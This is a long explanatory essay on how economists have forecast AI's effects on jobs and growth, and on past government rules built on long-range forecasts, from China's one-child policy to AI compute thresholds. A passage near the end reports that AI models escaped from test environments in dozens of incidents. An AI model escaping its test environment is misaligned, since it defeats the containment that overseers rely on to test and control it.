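For about a century, economists have forecast how machines will affect work, so some forecasts are old enough to check. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also expected people to work about fifteen hours a week by then.

Keynes forecast growth well. The four- to eightfold rise he predicted over a century requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1% a year, and output per person in the United States is already about seven times its 1930 level. However, full-time employees still work around forty hours a week. Someone content with the living standard of 1930 could earn it in well under fifteen hours a week, but most people have preferred to buy more. To forecast hours, Keynes needed to know what people would want once they were richer, and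 he could not infer that from his growth forecast.

The 1964 memorandum to President Johnson made a similar mistake. Its signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, thought computer-controlled machines had broken the link between jobs and income, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income. Unemployment was then about 5%, and it fell to 3.5% by 1969. The number of Americans with jobs has since more than doubled. Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 forecast was more accurate about factories, since American manufacturers now employ several million fewer people than they did then, partly because of imports. But several other industries absorbed the displaced workers, which he had not expected any to do.

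### Occupations at risk

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning experts whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used the answers to train an algorithm that estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on traits that distinguished the safe ones, such as a need for originality or dexterity. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70%. It is an estimate of how many jobs machines might become able to do, though newspapers often reported it as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

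Estimates of how many jobs are at risk of automation depend heavily on whether one counts occupations or tasks. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of what individual workers do and found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them spend part of the day on work that is hard to automate.

The OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Laurent Milanez later checked what had happened to employment in the high-risk occupations in 21 countries. It grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in the low-risk occupations. The ranking therefore had some value for predicting which occupations would grow slowly, although the high-risk ones did not shrink overall.

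Generative AI has since undermined Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by automation risk. They gave roofers a 90% chance of automation but software developers and mathematicians about 5% or less, because they expected originality to remain difficult for computers. People still repair roofs, but AI now writes software and solves open problems in mathematics.

Newer measures of AI exposure do not establish which jobs will grow either. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would gain workers by 2030, and found no relationship between their forecasts and a widely used measure of exposure to language models. The economists were most confident of growth in personal care and health, and expected the steepest declines among clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

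In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or possibly ten, AI would read scans better than they could. The ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa's essay "AI isn't replacing radiologists" reports that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

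Hinton was partly right about the software, which matches radiologists at spotting many specific conditions. But reading scans takes up perhaps only 36% of a radiologist's day, according to one study. If AI halved that time, each radiologist would save 18% of the day and could handle about 22% more patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 22%. Doctors order more scans when results come back faster, and the law and insurers generally still require a radiologist to sign the report.

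The history of bank tellers is a reason not to assume that the radiologists' boom will last. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American city branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. This nearly offset the cut, leaving almost 19 tellers for every 20 before (1.43 × 13). Looser rules on where banks could open branches also contributed to the increase.

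The United States had about 550,000 tellers in 2010, before phone banking made many branches unnecessary. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Introducing*, tellers made up nearly 5% of the 7 million people in financial services in 2023, or roughly 350,000. A 1985 prediction that machines would replace tellers would have looked wrong for 25 years and then increasingly right. The institute also finds that 64% of tellers are promoted within three years, so as teller jobs disappear, people without degrees also lose a first step into better jobs.

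### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), did without forecasts for individual occupations. He wanted to know how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. He relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the proportion by which their cost falls. His calculation has four steps:

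1. About 20% of American work, weighted by pay, consists of tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially.
2. Employers will find it profitable to use AI for only about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI reduces the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total cost, so the total falls by 14.4%.
4. TFP therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%, over ten years.

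That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments behind the third step used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He therefore lowered the total to about 0.53%.

Because the formula is a product, modest changes to several inputs have a large effect. The following table changes one input at a time and then all three:

| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
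|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| AI can help with 50% of work, not 20% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 80% of those tasks are profitable, not 23% | 16% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| Labour costs fall by 50%, not 27% | 4.6% | 26.7% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| All three changes | 40% | 26.7% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

Published estimates cover much of this range. Karger and colleagues' review of the literature cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Three OECD economists expect 0.25 to 0.6 points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is closer to Acemoglu's, with a total gain in output of only 1.5% by 2035.

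The first and third inputs are probably now too low. The 20% came from ratings of what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and the cost savings came from experiments in which people used early chatbots to write documents or answer customers. AI systems have improved since 2024 and can now complete longer pieces of work with little help.

The 23% is harder to judge. It came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A general-purpose language model spreads its development cost over millions of users, which should make AI profitable for many more tasks. But firms still have to reorganise their work and check the results, and better models only partly reduce these costs. The 23% affects the results in the table more than any other input, and it is also the hardest to predict from progress in AI.

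Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes but may not be for large ones, and Acemoglu's calculation leaves out scientific discoveries and new products that AI might make possible. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which AI automates production and research, the two speed each other up, and growth keeps accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

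The estimate could be too high because it omits a different effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If software becomes nearly free while a haircut takes as long as ever, people will spend a growing share of their income on haircuts and similar services, and further improvements in software will add less to economic growth.

### What the surveyed economists expect

Published estimates come only from people who choose to write papers. To find out what economists in general expect, Karger and colleagues contacted thousands of experts and paid participants to spend an average of eight hours on detailed forecasts. The 69 economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight.

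The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, whether or not employers use it. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a capable doctoral student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI beats every freelance programmer and paralegal, and finishes years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

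Software has moved faster than those odds imply. In May, METR found that AI could handle programming tasks 3.1 hours long. If that length has kept doubling every four months since then, it reached about ten hours by December, passing the slow scenario's mark four years early. At that rate, it would pass forty hours, or five working days, in the second half of 2027. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, so this comparison somewhat overstates AI's ability. In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond writing literature reviews. Physical work is further behind, and robotaxis still can't drive everywhere that people can.

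These are the median forecasts for 2050, with AI professionals from industry and policy combined:

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | 80% interval if rapid | Labour force participation if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
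| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. That rate would still be below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible. Even if AI can outdo people at most tasks, the economists see about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be below 1%, and some of them mentioned war, social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work as possible reasons.

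Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% when the survey ended. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute to AI the further 4.2-point fall to 55%, which is about 60% of the total fall and roughly 11 million people at today's population. Yet economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the scenario where participation falls to 55%, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the change.

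Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71%, and labour's share of income to fall to 45%. They still expect the typical household to be better off than with slow progress, with an inflation-adjusted income of $100,000 in 2050 instead of about $92,000. AI professionals expect faster growth than economists do, but a lower typical income of $95,000.

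Economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expect almost ordinary growth. In written explanations, they most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. They expected people to use generative AI in only about 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid.

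A rough calculation shows that the economists' growth forecast depends little on how likely they think rapid AI progress is. For the late 2020s, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the average probabilities the economists assign to the scenarios, these come to about 2.5%. If they instead gave rapid progress a 60% chance and moderate progress 40%, but expected the same growth in each scenario, their forecast would rise only to 3.0%.

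The calculation also fits the LEAP panel's answers to similar questions in February 2026. Its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in the main survey did, but their economic forecasts hardly differed. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed it prominently beside each question.

### Where the disagreement lies

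Tom Cunningham, later one of the organisers of the July statement, argued in 2025 that experts disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If *Y* is the outcome, such as growth, and *S* is the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

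The first term is the average spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing the scenario. Each term then divides again into individual economists' own uncertainty and differences between economists:

| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
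| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Knowing how far AI will have come by 2030 would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth forecasts, because economists' forecasts differ widely even when they assume the same AI progress. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since assuming rapid progress raises their growth forecasts by about a percentage point, that difference changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. But when economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

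Cunningham could still be partly right, because people who choose the same scenario may imagine different AI. One person may imagine AI that barely meets the definition of the rapid scenario, while another imagines AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues accept that this would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, but they consider the effect small.

The problem is bigger for 2050 because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030. Two economists who agree completely about 2030 may disagree about the next twenty years of AI research, and the method would treat this as disagreement about economic effects. The result is therefore more convincing for growth in 2030 than for participation in 2050.

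### What the economists expected policies to do

Karger and colleagues asked economists about six policies, each on its own. Retraining displaced workers was the most popular, with support from 71.8% of economists. The median economist expected it to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point (about 2.8 million people) if AI progress is rapid. Economists expected a large federal programme of AI research and infrastructure to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to growth. They expected a universal payment of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 points and leave growth unchanged. They did not expect more generous unemployment insurance or a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI to affect growth or participation.

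Economists' support for policies did not closely follow their forecasts. They expected a guaranteed government job to raise participation by 1 to 2 points, more than any other policy, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. They expected unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, yet 62.3% supported it, some because it would protect people during the transition. Economists evidently cared about costs and benefits beyond growth and participation.

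Forecasts of national totals can also miss large effects on displaced workers. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied wage insurance, a part of the proposed unemployment reform that makes up some of the difference when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs. In an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, wage insurance shortened unemployment by more than three months and raised later earnings by over $18,000. A policy can therefore help its recipients substantially without noticeably changing the national participation rate.

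None of the six policies would tax AI that replaces workers differently from AI that helps them, so the survey provides no forecast of the effects of steering AI in that way. Its results still suggest that economists would expect small effects, because even programmes costing tens of billions of dollars or more changed their forecasts by a couple of points at most.

### The economy in late 2026

Recent data can show whether the economy is moving towards the forecasts for 2030, though the last two columns below are for a date still three years away:

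| Measure | Latest | Economists' forecast for 2030 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour force participation | 61.8% | 61.0% | about 59% |
| Annual growth in output per hour | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The first two figures are for November 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment has fallen from 4.5% a year earlier, moving further from the 10 to 20% that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 AI might cause within five years. More than three of those years remain. Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, took its headline from newer Anthropic scenarios for three levels of disruption, which were not forecasts.

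Economists disagree even about what the November US jobs figures mean. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told the agency that hiring over three months was still enough to hold unemployment steady, because net immigration was close to zero. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million in a year, and quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong". Weinberg thinks employers have nearly run out of people to hire. Economists also expect rapid AI progress to shrink the labour force, but retirement and lower immigration are enough to shrink it without AI.

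Productivity has grown faster than most economists expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour had grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists had forecast that labour's share would fall by 2030, although they used a measure that started at a higher level.

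Generative AI cannot explain all of the improvement in productivity, which began three years before ChatGPT. The data are also too imprecise to test Acemoglu's estimate. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first figure of 3.6%, which the bureau raised to 4.9% about a month later. Both are annual rates, so the revision added about 0.3% to the level of output per hour, or nearly five years' worth of the gain that Acemoglu expected from AI.

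### The missing office jobs

The clearest change in employment is in office work. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). That left white-collar employment 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 trend, mostly because employers stopped hiring rather than because of layoffs.

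The size of the gap depends on the choice of trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, used the years 2015 to 2019, when these industries grew by a steady 1.9% a year, and found about twice as many missing jobs. The longer period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers the trend, while using the shorter one means assuming that the growth of five good years would have continued through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates.

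AI is one of several possible causes. The November report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The timing is another reason to doubt that AI is the cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in white-collar employment to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and few employers could have reorganised around it at once. However, output in these industries kept growing as employment fell, as one would expect if technology were replacing workers.

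Some employers may also be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) lists cost-cutting in anticipation of AI among the likely reasons for the decline. If so, forecasts about AI have already reduced employment, whether or not AI can do the work. Those expectations have been too high so far. In a McKinsey survey cited in Rike and Buchanan's *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (2026), 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% said it had in the next year's survey.

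Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations that use it heavily with others. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other jobs, while pay in those occupations rose. But in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, who work for an investment firm, found slower wage growth in the occupations that use AI most and no detectable effect on employment. They looked at workers of all ages, so they could easily have missed a fall among the youngest.

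In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the case for attributing the American decline to AI, since it may have other causes. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have suffered more from higher interest rates. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the overall mix of occupations changed little in the first 33 months after ChatGPT. This is evidence against mass displacement up to mid-2025, but entry-level jobs could still have been lost within each occupation.

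Comparisons of this kind also miss any effect AI has on the whole economy. If AI made firms richer and they hired more people everywhere, both groups of occupations would gain and the difference between them would not reflect that gain. If dismissed programmers took other jobs and pushed down pay there, the comparison would understate the harm. Economists can see that office hiring is weak and that young people have suffered most, but they cannot yet say how many of the missing jobs are due to AI.

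The newest long-range projections differ on whether the number of jobs will grow. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, projects that there could be as many as 5.6 million fewer jobs by 2040, with unemployment near 8%. Both expect moving workers into growing occupations to be the main difficulty, so a government could use either projection to plan retraining.

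## When governments built rules on long-range forecasts

The critics' third premise is that steering without good forecasts does more harm than waiting and repairing the damage. Governments have acted on uncertain long-range forecasts before, and the results include one of the most coercive policies of the twentieth century and one of its most successful treaties.

### China's one-child policy

The best-known forecast behind the one-child policy came from Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist and an expert in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains that a missile scientist was studying population because Mao's government had all but destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could go on working. According to Whyte's *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (2015), Song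 learned of *The Limits to Growth* on a trip abroad in the 1970s and became convinced that China had to cut its birth rate as fast as it could.

Part of Song's work was conditional forecasting. His group calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The arithmetic was sound, but the condition was already doubtful because fertility had fallen from about six births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

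The other part was a population target. Song claimed that the best population for China in 2080 would be under 700 million, about 30% below the 1982 census count. Two children per couple would not have met this target, because so many Chinese people were young that the population would have kept growing for decades as they had children. One child per couple makes each generation about half as large as the last.

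Song's optimum depended on how much food and water he thought China could supply and on how well he thought people ought to live. It was not a forecast, so no later data could have refuted it. The United Nations' 2024 projections put China's population at a little over 600 million in 2100, so the country may reach Song's optimum, though some years late. The Chinese government now fears that prospect and pays couples to have children.

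Scholars disagree about how much Song mattered. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that Song arbitrarily modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded the leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only way out. Whyte argues that the leaders began considering the policy in 1978, before Song made his projections, because they wanted economic growth to raise living standards instead of feeding more people, and that Song then gave them a scientific justification. The dates partly support Whyte, but leaders who already wanted fewer births could still have settled for a mixture of one-child and two-child families, and Song's figures were an argument against that compromise. If Whyte is right, a better forecaster might not have prevented the policy.

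Several Chinese provinces began restricting couples to one child in late 1979, and the Communist Party announced the policy nationally in an open letter on 25 September 1980. Officials enforced it brutally. In 1983 doctors performed 53 million abortions, sterilisations and insertions of contraceptive coils, more than twice as many as in 1979, and many of the women had not freely agreed.

The policy did much less to reduce births than its defenders claim. Whyte, drawing on research with Wang Feng and Yong Cai, calculates that about 70% of the fall in fertility between 1970 and 2015 came before 1980. The government was already enforcing limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside, so that earlier fall was not voluntary either. Fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980, partly because a new marriage law let people marry younger. The government aimed to keep the population below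 1.2 billion in 2000, but it reached nearly 1.27 billion. Demographers had calculated in the early 1980s that a two-child limit with a minimum marriage age of 25 could meet the target.

Chinese officials say the policy prevented 400 million births. In *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, Gietel-Basten and colleagues (2019) tested such claims by building a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries that had resembled China. They found that the limits of the 1970s reduced fertility considerably and that the one-child policy added little. In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) replies that they chose the characteristics for matching countries subjectively and therefore underestimated the effect. He also thinks researchers should judge the programme of birth limits as a whole, which makes its effect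 look larger.

The leaders could have changed the rule at any time. Their open letter suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years, and that ageing would not be a problem for at least forty. But nothing obliged them to check. They allowed exceptions from 1984, ignored a group of demographers who petitioned for a looser policy in 2004, and ended the one-child limit only in 2015. By then China had a shrinking workforce and millions of men who would never find wives, because many couples had aborted girls to make sure their only child was a boy. The government allowed three children in 2021. According to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, neither the looser limits nor the payments to parents have raised fertility significantly.

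### India's sterilisations

Indian officials and doctors sterilised about 11 million people between 1975 and 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under emergency powers. Officials had quotas to fill. They withheld pay, licences or housing from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. An official inquiry later recorded nearly 1,800 deaths.

Population forecasts were only one cause. Foreign governments and lenders who worried about famine had pressed India for years to reduce births, and Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that the United States should have backed a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children. But many poor countries received similar warnings and did not use force. India also had a record harvest in 1975–76, so famine was a less immediate danger than a decade earlier. The timing has more to do with the emergency, during which newspapers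 and courts could not restrain officials, and with the prime minister's son Sanjay, who made sterilisation his personal campaign.

Voters removed the government in March 1977, too late for most of the people already sterilised, and fewer than a million people had the operation in the following year. The election ended India's policy after two years, whereas China's lasted 35.

### The ozone layer

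In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs do not react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

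Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists knew how CFCs destroy ozone but could not agree on how much would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the figure to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, a loss that none of the models had predicted.

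Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft measurements released two weeks later settled the question for most of them. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, a cut that proved far too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

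The negotiators had prepared for being wrong. They required scientific assessments at least every four years, and if the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds vote was enough to tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covered. These changes bind every party without further ratification. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new gas is slower because each country has to ratify an amendment. One such amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers gases that replaced CFCs and that warm the planet but do not harm ozone. So far 164 parties have ratified it, according to WMO, the UN's weather agency.

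The reviews have fixed dates. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, published a timetable for the assessment due at the end of 2026. It required second drafts by 31 January and a review meeting in Geneva in July. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive summary as already published.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that chemical feedstocks, which the treaty largely exempts, and satellite debris could delay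 recovery by up to a decade.

Knowing the mechanism also helps scientists interpret bad news. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. Scientists can distinguish the effect of weather from a failing recovery because they measure chlorine separately from ozone.

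NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of its ozone layer was gone by 2065. Production might have grown more slowly even without a treaty, but waiting would still have caused damage that nobody could repair quickly, because the most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years.

### The European Union's draft AI Act

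The European Commission's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and imposed the strictest duties on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. This amounted to a forecast that companies would go on building AI for particular purposes. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can screen job applications, write software or answer medical questions. OpenAI had described one such model, GPT-3, nearly a year earlier, so the forecast missed an invention that already existed, as Ehrlich's had missed the new varieties of wheat.

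The draft's revision procedure would not have helped much, because the Commission could add high-risk uses to its list only within eight areas the draft already named. A model not designed for a particular use did not fit any of them.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the member states and the European Parliament were still negotiating the law. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before reaching agreement in December 2023. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

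The mistake did relatively little harm because the legislators discovered it before the law took effect. They were lucky to have worked slowly, because if they had finished just before ChatGPT arrived, they would have had to reopen the whole law.

### Computing thresholds

Legislators in Europe and California used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models are powerful enough for the strictest rules. A company can estimate this number before training starts, and bigger training runs have usually produced more capable models. But a fixed threshold depends on a forecast that dangerous abilities will keep requiring about as much computation as they did when the law passed.

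President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (additions, multiplications and the like) in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Californian bill used the same threshold in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and has been in force since January 2026.

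Newsom's objection in 2024 proved more accurate than the forecast behind the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legal definition of a frontier model therefore excludes some models at the frontier, and for those models Anthropic does not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires before the release of a new frontier model.

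The threshold still has some use. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN says that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" allows for the company's largest models having used more. Training even one model above the threshold also makes a company a frontier developer, and it must publish a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

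As training methods improve, more models will fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If these methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a model that needs *C* operations to train today will need *C*/*g*ᵗ in *t* years. If *g* is 3, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the threshold soon afterwards.

The European Union's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵, a tenth of California's, so under that assumption it would stay useful for about two years longer. The European Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. In California, a state department must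 recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

A lower threshold does more harm if it turns out to be too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, opposes a 10²⁵ threshold for American federal law because it would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations. Four days later, Kaplan gave a figure less than a tenth as high for most of Anthropic's models. Better forecasting would not have helped outsiders, because they were mistaken about models that already existed in 2026 and needed the companies to disclose what they had done.

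Another possibility is to measure something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods lower the loss even when the amount of computation stays the same, so such a limit would take them into account. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could improve a model in that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

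SB 53 depends less on its forecast than the threshold suggests, because it mostly requires companies to publish information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

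Lobbying may also explain the light requirements. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Transparency rules are easier to defend when forecasts are poor, but companies also accept them most readily.

California is already considering stronger rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations published on 18 November, after AI models had escaped from test environments in dozens of incidents. They include mandatory independent testing, power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and power to limit AI that designs its own successors. These are still only recommendations, but California proposed this major revision less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

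### Why some rules did more harm than others

| Case | Knowledge of the mechanism | Can the rule's harm be undone? | Revision | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-child policy | Good for births, poor for the limits on resources | Mostly not | At the leaders' discretion | Women, children and later generations |
| Indian sterilisations | The same | Rarely | After an election | Mostly poor men and women |
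| Montreal Protocol | Good for the chemistry, poor for the size of the loss | Yes, at a cost in money | Assessments at least every four years, then a vote | Chemical companies and their customers |
| 2021 draft AI Act | Poor | Yes | During negotiations | Hardly anyone, since it never took effect |
| Computing thresholds | Moderate, and getting worse | Yes | By the Commission in Europe, by the legislature in California | AI companies, or the public if a dangerous model escapes the rules |

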